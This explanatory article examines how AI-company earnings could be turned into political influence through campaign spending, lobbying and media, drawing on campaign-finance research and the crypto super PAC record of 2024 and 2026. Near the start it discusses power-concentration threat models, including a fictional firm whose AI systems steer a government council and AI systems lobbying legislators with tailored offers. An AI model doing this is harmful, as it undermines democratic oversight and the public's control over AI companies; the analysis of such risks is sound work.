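# Converting AI-derived wealth into political influence through campaign spending, lobbying and media ownership

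## How AI earnings could become political influence

In most democracies, companies and rich individuals pay for election advertising, hire lobbyists, buy newspapers and broadcasters, and fund organisations that promote their views. Political scientists have argued for decades about how much political influence this spending buys. A company with an artificial intelligence (AI) lead, meaning more capable AI than its rivals, may come to earn far more than any earlier political spender had available, and its owners may want to use some of that money to shape what governments do.

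Political influence here means a change in who holds office, or in what officials decide, that would not have happened without the spender. A donor who backs a candidate certain to win therefore gains no influence through the win, and neither does a company whose lobbyists push for a bill that was going to pass anyway.

AI income becomes political influence in several steps. The income has to become cash that its owner can spend. The cash then buys a political input, such as advertising time, a team of lobbyists, a news outlet or a permanent organisation. That input has to change how people vote or how officials behave, and the change has to reach policy. Any of these steps can fail. A founder may be unable to sell shares, voters may ignore the advertisements, and a grateful senator may be in the minority and unable to pass anything. In the US midterm elections to Congress in November 2026,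 twenty people put more than $2 billion into federal races, and most of the billionaires' money favoured Republicans, but Democrats won both chambers (Cameron, *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*, 2026). The result does not prove that the money had no effect, because Republicans might have lost by more without it.

### Why people who study AI takeoff ask about it

Much of the interest in this topic comes from people who study AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that period lasts only a few years, many of the physical things a leading company might want will arrive late. A chip factory or a large power station takes years to build, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. A government already exists, with courts,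 regulators, an army and the power to grant or refuse building permits. Anyone who can steer its decisions gets some use of all these without building anything. A company could therefore gain political influence before its factories are built, and that influence could help it build them sooner.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, that she expects AI to create a much faster loop between money and the ability to get things done. A billionaire who wants a great deal of work done today has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to do it and coordinate them, and organisations stop being efficient beyond a certain size. With AI workers, the billionaire could pay for more copies, though a shortage of computing power could slow the loop. In politics, this would speed up work such as research, drafting and campaign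 planning, but its effect on steps that depend on other people making up their minds is less clear.

Hadshar also wrote the fullest statement of the worry, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. The argument begins with automation, which moves income from workers to the owners of capital. If AI systems also take over AI research, one developer may pull far ahead of the others and earn trillions of dollars a year while its monopoly lasts. Its owners could then be rich enough to easily influence existing institutions or bypass them. Governments would meanwhile have less reason to look after their citizens, since AI companies would pay most of the taxes and nobody would need the citizens' labour. More wealth makes further political influence easier to get, and that influence makes it easier to prepare an outright seizure of power. Hadshar imagines AI systems lobbying every member of Congress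 with a tailored approach, offering money and superhuman help with re-election, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well such techniques would work.

Campaign money is only one source of political influence. In the profile's fictional scenario, a company called Apex AI obtains three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees AI. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models, which run on Apex systems, predict collapse, and the proposal fails. Apex has this influence without anyone buying an advertisement, because the state depends on its technology, and a register of donations would not show it. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) similarly fear that such trends could end with wealth and power so concentrated that only the façade of democracy remains.

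Barnett's *The Closing Window* addresses the narrower question of whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. It lists the growing influence of AI companies as one of fifteen ways governments might lose that ability. The people who lead these companies tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect enormous personal rewards from it, so Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint much as they lobby against regulation now, possibly using their own AI systems to help win over the public.

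Barnett rates company influence as a reversible obstacle, while 80,000 Hours holds that concentrated power would entrench itself. These views conflict less than they seem to, because even a few years of influence at the wrong time could do permanent harm. In Barnett's scheme, company influence worsens the problem of states refusing international verification. That refusal may lead to the development of catastrophically dangerous models, which Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse.

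80,000 Hours also gives reasons to doubt its worry. AI may turn out less powerful than its developers hope, or no developer may keep a large lead. Voters, the press, civil society and people who are already powerful would all resist a newcomer if they could tell what was happening. The economy is also fairly dispersed to begin with, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Much of this will stay speculative for some time, but the worry also depends on money turning into political influence at a useful rate, which people can check against past elections and legislation.

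### How AI wealth becomes cash

Company profit is the simplest case. Much of it arrives as cash that managers can spend on politics without first distributing it to anyone, although federal law bars corporations from giving directly to candidates for federal office. Such spending has grown. Xinhua's *How big money is shaping 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) cites a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which put corporate spending on federal elections at $517 million in the 15 months to March 2026, up from $461 million in the whole previous two-year cycle. Managers must still answer to directors and shareholders, who may not share their politics or may dislike the publicity.

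Companies distribute profit to shareholders by paying dividends or buying back their own shares. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about double the figure of a year earlier. On 17 November it reported this result and announced a dividend of $0.25 a share, payable on 23 December, 59 days after the quarter ended. Nvidia has roughly 24 billion shares, so the dividend comes to about $6 billion, and someone who owned 1% of the company would get about $60 million before tax. Including buybacks, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders during the quarter, but only shareholders who sell receive cash from a buyback.

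Founders usually hold most of their wealth as shares, and how fast they can use it depends on whether the shares trade on a stock exchange. If they do, a sale settles within days, though selling a large stake takes longer. Under the standard US rule, an insider may sell, in any three months, up to 1% of the company's shares or an average week's trading volume, whichever is larger. Because insiders often know things that the market does not, many sell through plans fixed in advance. Rules adopted in 2022 make directors and officers wait at least 90 days before the first sale under a new plan. Founders who sell also face tax, lose votes in the company, and risk pushing the price down if the sale is big.

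Founders can avoid most of the drawbacks of selling shares by borrowing against them. A bank lends a fraction of what the shares are worth, and the founder keeps both shares and votes and owes no capital gains tax on the loan. The cash can arrive within weeks of the bank agreeing terms. If the share price falls, however, the lender can demand repayment or more collateral. For an AI founder, this would tend to happen when the industry was in trouble, which may be when political help was most valuable.

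Shares in a private company can't be sold on a public market. Founders can wait for a tender offer, in which outside investors buy existing shares at a set price, or for a stock market listing. Preparing a listing often takes most of a year, and the banks that run it usually forbid insiders to sell for about 180 days afterward. Employees face the same waits, and they commonly earn their shares over four years. Each employee has much less than a founder, but a listing can turn thousands of them into potential donors within the same few months, and there is no reason to expect them all to back the same side.

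Share prices also reflect profits that investors expect but the company has not yet earned. A founder who sells shares or borrows against them today is in effect spending income that the company may not earn until the 2030s, if at all. An AI company's owners may therefore have large sums to spend on politics well before the company makes any profit.

### AI income beside the cost of elections

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates federal campaign money, tracks it in two-year cycles. No single figure covers all spending in a cycle, so a comparison has to use partial ones. The FEC's *Statistical Summary of 24-Month Campaign Activity of the 2023-2024 Election Cycle* (2025) gives spending by presidential candidates, and USAFacts' *How much are candidates spending for the 2026 midterm?* (2026) gives spending by candidates for Congress up to late October. The broadest count comes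 from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, whose total Greenwood reports in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (2026). It includes state and local races but counts only advertising. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) gives Bloomberg's figure for the largest single donor, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX.

Nvidia made an average profit of about $720 million a day in its latest quarter. The last column shows how long the company would take to earn each sum at that rate.

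| Political spending | Amount | Nvidia's earning time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's donations, 2026 cycle | $486 million | 16 hours | Political Wire |
| Presidential candidates, 2023–24 | $1.8 billion | 2.5 days | FEC |
| House and Senate candidates, 2025–26 | $3.2 billion | 4.5 days | USAFacts |
| All political advertising, 2025–26 | over $12 billion | 17 days | Greenwood |

The rows overlap, since candidates buy much of the advertising, and nothing suggests that Nvidia's directors want to spend its profit this way. The companies that train the leading AI models are also in a different position from Nvidia, because they and their cloud providers pay for the chips. But private fortunes are also large compared with political spending. 80,000 Hours put the wealth of the world's three richest men at around $1 trillion, and one percent of that would pay for most of the political advertising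 in a record cycle. The owner of a leading AI fortune could clearly afford a budget many times larger than today's, though whether that would change the outcome is a separate question.

### What the money pays for

US law lets a person give a candidate no more than $3,500 per election (Cameron). Much larger sums go elsewhere, and most of them pay for independent expenditures, meaning spending for or against a candidate that the spender does not coordinate with any candidate. US law sets no limit on this spending. It usually goes through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures but may not give to candidates. Super PACs date from 2010, when two court rulings made them possible.

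A donor who wants privacy can give to a nonprofit that may engage in politics without publicly naming its donors, usually one organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. The nonprofit can pass the money to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit in its reports instead of the original donor. Few people give on a large scale. According to figures Cameron cites from the research group OpenSecrets, 1% of donors supplied 98% of donations to outside groups in the 2026 cycle.

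Spenders can also get three different things in return, and people often confuse them. Access is a meeting or hearing with an official. It is the easiest of the three to observe and to mistake for influence, because an official can listen to a chief executive and then do what they had already planned. A policy change is a decision that would have gone the other way without the spender. Control of office means that the spender's money determines who makes the decisions. This can be worth more than any one policy change, because an officeholder settles many questions that the spender never hears about and could not have lobbied on. But this control is not secure, because a senator who owes their seat to a donor may still follow their voters, their party or their own opinions.

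### The conversion lag

The conversion lag is the time between earning money and gaining the political influence it buys. It has four parts: raising the cash, spending it, waiting for the spending to take effect, and waiting for that effect to reach policy.

A company can spend from its own account immediately, but a founder who has to wait for a stock market listing may need well over a year to raise cash. Money can then be spent on advertising very quickly. In the last ten weeks before the 2026 midterms, 22 new super PACs appeared and spent about $637 million, according to a CNBC analysis that Cameron cites. Musk spent $41 million in the final days alone, according to Political Wire. Lobbyists take longer to become useful, and building a news outlet or policy organisation that people trust may take years.

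How long the money then takes to affect who sits in Congress depends on the election calendar, even if the spender does nothing differently. Profit that Nvidia earned in the quarter to 25 October 2026 reaches shareholders as a dividend on 23 December, seven weeks after the midterms. The next general election for Congress is on 7 November 2028, and the winners take their seats in January 2029, more than 26 months after the quarter closed. On the same two-month timetable, profit from the quarter that ended in late April 2026 would have reached shareholders in June. They could have spent it on advertising for the November election and helped to seat a new member of Congress in January 2027, a little over eight months after the quarter's end. A lead in AI does not bring federal elections forward, though special elections and state contests offer some earlier openings.

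Even if a company's spending helps a candidate win, that candidate holds only one seat. A bill needs a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature, and agencies may then take a year or more to write the detailed rules. 80,000 Hours worries that very fast AI progress could make elections too slow to matter much, so that voters lose their main check on powerful companies. The same slowness would hamper a company that tried to buy influence through elections, so in an AI takeoff lasting a year or two, it would probably gain more by influencing officials already in office.

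The prospect of campaign spending can influence some officials before any money is spent, because they will be thinking about the next election. A member of Congress who expects a hostile campaign in 2028 may vote differently in 2027. How much they give way presumably depends on whether they think attack advertisements would work.

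## What campaign spending does to votes

The candidate who spends more wins about nine in ten races for the US House of Representatives, according to the Institute for Free Speech (2009), an advocacy group that opposes limits on campaign money. It also found that only one of more than 5,000 House challengers between 1972 and 2006 won after spending less than $100,000. Officeholders who see figures like these may well conclude that a hostile donor could end their careers.

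The figures would look much the same, though, if money had no effect on voters. Donors prefer candidates who can win, so a popular and experienced challenger attracts money as well as votes, and would have won many of those votes anyway. Similarly, a challenger who raises $50,000 and loses by forty points probably lost for the same reasons that donors gave so little. LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending* describes donors and parties concentrating on the most promising challengers and the most vulnerable incumbents. Candidates in a safe House seat spend a combined $500,000 or so on average, compared with more than $2.5 million in a toss-up seat.

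Incumbents' spending biases the comparison in the other direction. A member with a safe seat has little need to spend, while one in trouble raises everything they can, so the incumbents who spend most are often the ones doing worst. Milyo (2013), in *Campaign Spending and Electoral Competition*, explains that when early researchers simply compared spending with votes, challengers' spending seemed very effective and incumbents' spending seemed useless or even harmful. Neither result was a believable measure of how an additional dollar would affect votes.

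### Separating the money from the candidate

Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, avoided much of this problem by studying House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Suppose a challenger loses to the same incumbent in two consecutive elections but has twice as much money the second time. The district and the candidates' charm and competence are much the same in both years, so they can't explain a change in the result. Levitt compared the change in spending with the change in the vote. He found that challengers' spending had about a tenth of the effect estimated in earlier work, and that spending by either side made very little difference.

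Milyo, an economist and a fellow of the libertarian Cato Institute, applied Levitt's estimates to the 76 closest House races of 2012. On each side, the candidate and friendly outside groups together spent an average of roughly $4 million to $5 million. A further $100,000 would have added between 0.016 and 0.019 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote, or fewer than 40 votes in a district where 200,000 people vote. The effect would have been larger when Levitt wrote, because his model assumes diminishing returns and campaigns were cheaper then.

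Repeat contests are an unrepresentative sample, since most losing challengers don't run again. The method also can't account for things that change between the two elections, such as a scandal that brings a challenger both donations and votes. Milyo checked the first problem with more years of data and found much the same result. Thomas Stratmann and Alan Gerber used different methods and found larger effects. Stratmann compared elections within the same districts and adjusted for local advertising prices. Gerber studied Senate races and looked for factors that change how much a candidate spends without otherwise affecting the vote, such as the candidate's personal wealth.

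In the 2012 races Milyo examined, an extra $1 million would add 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points to a candidate's vote share on Levitt's estimates, 0.6 to 0.7 on Stratmann's and 1.1 to 1.3 on Gerber's. Gerber's estimates are about seven times Levitt's, but even Gerber's are modest, and Levitt's are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Milyo also examined incumbents whose budgets rose because they had gained power on a committee or because campaign finance law had changed. These incumbents spent more but got no more votes, though some may have used the extra money to campaign less hard.

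All three researchers measured spending by candidates, but an AI company or its owners would mostly pay for independent expenditures. For the conversion, Milyo assumes that a dollar from an outside group has as much effect as a dollar from the campaign. It may have less, because the group can't coordinate its message with the candidate. It may also buy less advertising, because broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rates close to an election but don't have to offer those rates to super PACs.

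### Experiments with real campaigns

A field experiment randomly assigns which voters a campaign contacts, so the voters it contacts should not differ beforehand from the rest. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines the results of 40 such experiments and a few natural experiments with nine original studies. The campaigns chose their own targets and messages, and used mail, phone calls, door-to-door canvassing or advertisements.

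The average effect of contact within two months of a general election was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. The best guess is that a campaign wins over one voter for every 800 it contacts, and it may win over none. Researchers often express such results as a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who change their behaviour because of a message, among those who receive it and did not already agree with it. If half of the voters already support the candidate, an effect of 0.13 points means a persuasion rate of about 0.26%.

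Some individual experiments show much larger effects than this. J-PAL's *Does Campaign Spending Work in the United States?* describes mail experiments by Gerber in which a challenger's margin grew by one vote for every 12 households that received the mail, while incumbents' mail had a negligible effect. But Kalla and Broockman include Gerber's experiments in their average, and the general election results from those experiments range from a loss of about two points to a gain of about four, with none clearly different from zero.

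Kalla and Broockman's own studies tested face-to-face conversations, which they expected to work better than mail. Working America, an affiliate of the main US labour federation, first recruited voters to what looked like an ordinary opinion survey. Its canvassers then visited them and delivered either a political message or an unrelated one. Both conversations began the same way, so the researchers could compare the people in each group who opened the door. Later surveys asked them about the candidates again. In the experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was almost exactly zero.

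A lack of skill at persuasion probably does not explain Working America's result. The organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, measured a week after the visits. It also raised turnout by nearly two points in North Carolina in 2016. The two parties' efforts cancelling out cannot explain the result either. The opponent did not know which voters were in which group, so any extra advertising in response would have reached both. Nor had the voters had too much doorstep persuasion, since most had received no other.

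Timing did matter. Kalla and Broockman collected four cases in which campaigns contacted voters early and researchers measured opinion more than once. The figures below are in percentage points of support, and only those in the first results column are statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Election and method | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
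|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Governor, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ohio senator, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington state legislature, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

In Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas, the effect of television advertisements disappeared within a week. A campaign that tests its advertisements in spring could easily mistake a brief effect for a lasting one. Early money is also less useful to a donor than it seems, at least for persuasion in a general election, because a lead bought in June may be gone by November.

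### Why party labels matter so much

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is based on what voters already know. Advertising can tell people something new or make them give more weight to something they knew. By late October news coverage has usually done both, so voters have had the chance to learn the facts they care about. They also see the candidates' parties on the ballot, and most Americans now agree with their party on most issues. As a result, few people would switch sides because of one more fact.

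If this is right, persuasion should work better where the ballot carries no party label or where all the candidates belong to the same party. Ballot measures fit this prediction well. Across 23 estimates, contact moved the vote by an average of 3.23 points (interval 1.44 to 5.03). In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers left leaflets about two state contests with the same voters. The leaflets had a clear effect in the state supreme court race, where the ballot did not list parties. In the governor's race, where the ballot listed them, the estimated effect was less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

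The evidence on primaries is weaker than summaries of this research tend to suggest. The average effect was 4.51 points, but the interval runs from −1.40 to 10.42, which includes zero. The average rests on seven estimates that range from less than half a point for automated calls to 42 points for visits by the candidate. One mail experiment gave a more precise estimate of 1.40 points, with an interval from 0.62 to 2.18. Money probably persuades more voters in primaries than in general elections, but how many more is quite unclear.

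General elections also have exceptions. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights used a survey to find voters who agreed with it, then wrote to tell them that their Republican senator did not consistently support those rights. The letter moved the vote by about four points among those who got it. Few campaigns have an incumbent so out of step with the voters on such a familiar issue, and most voters don't answer surveys.

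Working America used its early experiments to find which voters were responding, then sent its canvassers to more people like them. In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a summary for practitioners, Kalla and Broockman reported that this won 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. The follow-up comparisons lacked random assignment, and Kalla and Broockman's more cautious academic article says the successes may be flukes. If the method works, it favours spenders who can pay for large experiments before the real campaign begins.

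### Television advertising

Television takes a large share of campaign budgets, but Kalla and Broockman had little evidence on it. Their average for late contact in general elections included only two television estimates, both compatible with anything from a loss of two points to a gain of more than one. Other researchers have learned more by comparing counties on either side of a border between television markets. Each part of the US belongs to a market centred on a city, and the borders often run through a state. Two neighbouring rural counties may therefore have similar voters and the same candidates but see very different numbers of political advertisements. Campaigns buy the time mainly to reach the cities, so the difference in advertising between these counties is close to accidental.

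Economists who used these borders to study presidential elections from 2004 to 2012 found that increasing one party's advertising advantage by one standard deviation, a typical difference between places, raised its lead in the vote by about half a percentage point. Political scientists later applied the method to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, counting broadcast advertisements in the last 64 days of each campaign. They found that one airing had two to four times as much effect in races for governor, Senate and House as in presidential races, and 10 to 19 times as much in races for other statewide offices, such as attorney general or treasurer.

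The two groups disagreed about why advertising works. The presidential study, like most earlier work, found little effect on total turnout, but the economists concluded that advertising changed which party's supporters voted. If so, an advertisement for a Democratic senator should also help other Democrats on the ballot, since the people it brings out will mostly vote for them too. The larger study found little sign of this. It also found that voters knew less about candidates for lower offices and changed their opinions of them more readily after seeing advertisements, which suggests that advertising works by persuading voters. Outside spenders would then have the most effect in races with unfamiliar candidates.

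These results conflict less with the field experiments than they appear to. A half-point change in the lead means only one voter in 400 has switched sides, which is well inside Kalla and Broockman's margin of error. Also, most of their experiments measured the effect of one extra contact, whereas an advertising advantage can mean hundreds of extra airings. Effects too small to detect individually could add up to enough to matter in a close race. Kalla and Broockman accept this possibility, and their data do not rule it out.

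Campaigns also test advertisements on paid survey respondents before buying airtime. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, David Broockman and colleagues analysed an archive of 146 such tests from the 2018 and 2020 elections, covering 617 advertisements. Some advertisements persuaded noticeably more people than others, and the usual theories about what makes a good advertisement were poor predictors of which ones would do so. A campaign that can test dozens and broadcast the best one widely gets more for its money than one that has to guess. The tests measured opinion soon after people watched, so the results probably overstate the effect that lasts until election day.

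### Proposition 22 and the candidates who paid for themselves

California's Proposition 22 is a well-known case of companies funding a successful campaign for a law they wanted. A 2019 state law would have required firms such as Uber and Lyft to treat many of their drivers as employees. The firms drafted an exemption and put it to the voters in November 2020. They and their allies spent about $200 million, roughly ten times as much as the labour unions and other opponents, and won with 58.6% of the vote, spending about $20 for each vote in favour. The measure took effect a little over a year after it was filed, and the firms did not need to persuade a majority of legislators.

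For the money to have changed the result, it must have supplied at least 8.6 points of the yes vote. This is more than the average effect of a single contact in the ballot measure experiments, but Uber and Lyft reached voters many times. They could also send messages through their own apps, which the spending total doesn't include, and their threat to suspend service in the state gave customers another reason to vote yes. The spending may well have decided the result, but the margin alone isn't enough to prove it.

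In 2010, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric spent about $46 million on California's Proposition 16, which would have made it harder for local governments to set up public power suppliers. The measure lost narrowly, even though its opponents had only around $100,000. Unsure voters often prefer to leave the law as it is, so it is probably easier for a company to block a measure than to pass its own.

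Many rich candidates have spent heavily and lost. Meg Whitman, the former head of eBay, put about $144 million of her own money into the 2010 race for governor of California and lost by nearly 13 points. Linda McMahon, a wrestling executive, spent close to $100 million on two Senate campaigns in Connecticut and lost both. Michael Bloomberg spent more than $1 billion seeking the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 and won only American Samoa. Primary voters had no party label to guide them, but they had already heard a great deal about Bloomberg's rivals from the news.

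These defeats are also a biased sample. People who pay for their own campaigns often do so because they lack the supporters and experience that attract donations, so they might have done even worse without the money. Some self-funded candidates do win, such as J. B. Pritzker, an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune, who spent about $170 million of his own money to win the 2018 election for governor of Illinois. But he was a Democrat in a Democratic state, and his opponent was unpopular.

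### The cost of changing a close result

Suppose a House candidate loses by 51% to 49%. An extra point of vote share would have produced a tie, so anyone who wanted a different winner had to buy slightly more than that. The three estimates that Milyo compares all use the logarithm of spending. If a candidate's side already spends *S* and someone adds *x*, the gain in percentage points is

gain = *b* × ln(1 + *x*/*S*)

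where *b* measures how strongly votes respond to money. Working back from Milyo's figures, *b* is about 5.8 on Gerber's estimates, 3.1 on Stratmann's and 0.77 on Levitt's. In the close races of 2012, the average challenger's side spent $3.9 million. One more point would then have cost about $0.7 million, $1.5 million or $10.4 million respectively. Since Levitt's estimate is statistically compatible with no effect, there is no firm upper limit.

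The price also grows in proportion to what the side is already spending. If the side is spending $20 million, as it might in a heavily contested race today, the same point costs $3.8 million, $7.6 million or $53 million. All of these sums apply only if the other side doesn't respond. If its donors match the new money, most of the gain disappears.

The field experiments let us compare the cost of winning over voters in a general election and a primary. The example below assumes that 300,000 people vote in the general election and 40,000 in the primary. Each race has two candidates, and the loser is two points behind. Each voter who switches sides closes the gap by two votes. A contact costs $1, a round figure for a piece of mail. The general election column uses Kalla and Broockman's average effect for late contact, and the primary column uses the effect from the mail experiment described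 above.

| | General election | Primary |
|---|---|---|
| Losing margin | 6,000 votes | 800 votes |
| Voters who must switch | 3,000 | 400 |
| Effect of one contact | 0.13 points | 1.40 points |
| Contacts needed | 2.3 million | 29,000 |
| Cost | $2.3 million | $29,000 |
| Cost at the ends of the 95% interval | $545,000 to no limit | $18,000 to $65,000 |

The primary is about 80 times cheaper, partly because fewer people need to switch and partly because each contact does more. The general election figure is also optimistic, because the campaign would have to contact every voter more than seven times, and the seventh contact is unlikely to work as well as the first. The primary figure depends on a single experiment, and it would be five times higher if the campaign in that experiment sent each voter five pieces of mail. Using Kalla and Broockman's average for all primaries instead lowers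 the best guess to about $9,000, but it leaves the cost with no upper limit because the interval for the effect includes zero. In a crowded primary, some voters will switch from candidates other than the leader, and each of them closes the gap by only one vote.

Even allowing generously for these problems, an outside group could intervene in many primaries for the price of one contested general election. Because campaigns seem to influence voters more easily in primaries, Kalla and Broockman suggest that interest groups may also find it easier to threaten officeholders there than in general elections. Most House districts are safe for one party, so the primary usually decides who gets the seat, and a member who would never lose to the other party may still have to take a primary threat seriously.

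## What AI and crypto super PACs won and lost in 2024 and 2026

The cryptocurrency industry built a political strategy on threats of this kind. Its super PAC network, Fairshake, spent heavily in the 2024 elections, and less than nine months later the president signed a law the industry wanted. AI investors copied the strategy for the 2026 midterms, in which both industries lost most of the competitive general elections they spent money on.

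### How the method works

Fairshake consists of a lead super PAC and two affiliates, one for Republican candidates and one for Democrats. Most of its money comes from the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They publicly give far more than any single race requires, so every legislator knows the money is there. *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake had $64 million left after the 2024 elections and had raised another $129 million by early 2026. White runs Tech Influence Watch, which tracks crypto and AI money in politics, and is a severe critic of both industries.

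The network then spends heavily against one prominent opponent. In California's March 2024 Senate primary, it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman who favoured strict financial regulation. *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller, 2025) reports that Porter had taken no real position on crypto at that point. A week after she lost, the industry was citing her defeat as a warning to other candidates, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Titans Threaten to Unleash War Chest on Hostile Lawmakers* (2024).

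Smaller sums go to candidates who will probably win anyway, who may remember the help and whose victories raise the network's win rate. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group with links to Coinbase, endorsed a list of candidates in 2024, 82% of whom already had at least a 75% chance of winning, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

The advertisements rarely mention the industry, since few voters choose a senator based on the candidate's views on digital assets. Fortune (2024) noted that the crypto super PACs' advertisements in battleground races avoided the subject altogether. The advertisement against Porter accused her of taking money from banks, drug companies and oil companies, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024).

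In the final step, legislators who saw what happened to Porter, and who know how much money is left, may drop a bill or change a vote without Fairshake spending anything against them. A crypto advocate told Mueller that the network wanted to build a "mystique". The method is hard to assess because a legislator who gives in out of fear does not appear in any spending record and looks just like one who agreed with the industry all along.

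### The 2024 campaign and the laws that followed

Crypto super PACs spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections. They spent the most, $40 million, to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. They spent about $20 million more to support two Democrats in close Senate races, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan. One of the super PACs, Fairshake, also joined campaigns against two left-wing House Democrats, Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush. The super PACs got the result they wanted in all five races.

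On 22 May 2024, eleven weeks after Porter's defeat, the House passed a crypto bill that the industry supported. According to *Fairshake*, a trade-press profile of the network, 71 Democrats voted for it. The Senate never took it up, but after the election Congress passed a narrower bill, the Genius Act. It set rules for stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose issuers promise to hold them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The Senate passed it on 17 June 2025 by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour. The House passed it a month later, and President Trump signed it on 18 July. Mueller notes that several members whom Fairshake had helped to elect sat on the committees that drafted it.

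If the money did buy this law, it took about 16 months from Porter's defeat, or eight and a half from the general election. Few major bills get through Congress much faster. This is the strongest recent evidence that election spending can buy policy quickly, so it matters whether the same things would have happened without the money.

### What else explains crypto's success

Porter probably lost for other reasons. California puts all the candidates on one primary ballot, and the top two advance. Porter came third with about 15% of the vote, less than half the share of the Republican in second place. The $10 million of advertising is unlikely to account for a gap that wide.

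The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a more experienced group, also spent money in many of Fairshake's other victories. Mueller found that AIPAC, its super PAC or its employees had put money into 61 of the 65 congressional races that Fairshake entered. AIPAC's super PAC started attacking Bowman a month before Fairshake did and spent almost five times as much. Two people with direct knowledge of Fairshake's discussions said that it followed AIPAC's lead, and one of them thought it wanted headlines from races that seemed like sure things. Fairshake denies this. AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates in that cycle, so many of their races would have overlapped anyway.

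AIPAC did not spend against Brown, so the industry has a better claim to have decided the Ohio race. But Brown lost by 3.6 points in a state that Trump carried by 11. If Moreno's side would have spent $150 million without the industry's $40 million, the formula in the previous section suggests that the extra money moved the margin by roughly 0.4 points on Levitt's estimates, 1.5 on Stratmann's and 2.7 on Gerber's. All three are smaller than Brown's losing margin, though Gerber's estimate would be just large enough to account for it if Moreno's side would otherwise have had only $100 million. Brown would also have lost his committee chairmanship even if he had kept his seat, because Republicans would have won the Senate without Ohio.

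Crypto money is more likely to have decided the Michigan seat. Slotkin won by about 19,000 votes, or 0.3 points. Fairshake spent about $10 million on her, which on the same assumption would be worth 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7 points of margin, so the spending would have been decisive under two of the three estimates. Her opponent, Mike Rogers, said in 2017 that he was "not a big fan of Bitcoin" but supported crypto by 2024. White suspects he changed his position in the hope of attracting the industry's money, which would mean Fairshake influenced him without spending anything on him.

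Much of what the crypto industry gained came from the White House. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, pursued crypto firms aggressively under President Biden. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes a radical change under Trump, whose SEC chair used to advise the industry. Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race, although crypto companies and executives supported Trump in other ways. With a friendly president and Republican majorities in both chambers, some kind of stablecoin law was likely whatever Fairshake did.

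The effect of campaign spending is easy to overestimate, as two Florida special elections in April 2025 show. Crypto super PACs spent more than $2 million to help two Republicans, Randy Fine and Jimmy Patronis, and within four months both had voted for the industry's bills. White calls this an immediate return on investment. But almost every House Republican voted for those bills, so any other Republican in those seats would very probably have done the same.

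Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and Republicans had 53 seats, so the Genius Act could not pass without Democratic support. If Fairshake's money influenced the law, it most likely did so through the 18 Democratic senators who voted for it. Fairshake had helped to elect two of them, Gallego and Slotkin. Some of the 18 may have feared a campaign like the one against Brown, and others may have thought that stablecoins needed rules.

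### The Clarity Act and Ohio in 2026

The industry cared more about its next bill, the Clarity Act, which would have split oversight of crypto between the SEC and a much smaller regulator and given the smaller one most of the control. On 15 September 2026 the bill failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50, when it needed 60 to advance (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). No Democrat voted to advance it, not even Gallego or Slotkin.

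Fairshake had more money than in 2024, and the industry had regularly threatened to repeat what it did in Ohio. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, a hostile account in the left-wing magazine *The American Prospect*, suggests that senators had realised most of these threats were empty, since crypto usually backs candidates who would win anyway. She also blames the Trump family's own crypto businesses, which made the industry toxic to Democrats. Three Republicans opposed the bill because they worried about its effect on lending by community banks. The Senate had changed very little since it passed the Genius Act in 2025, and Fairshake's fund had grown, so money alone can't explain why that act passed. The money may have helped to win votes from Democrats who had no strong reason to refuse in 2025 but did by 2026.

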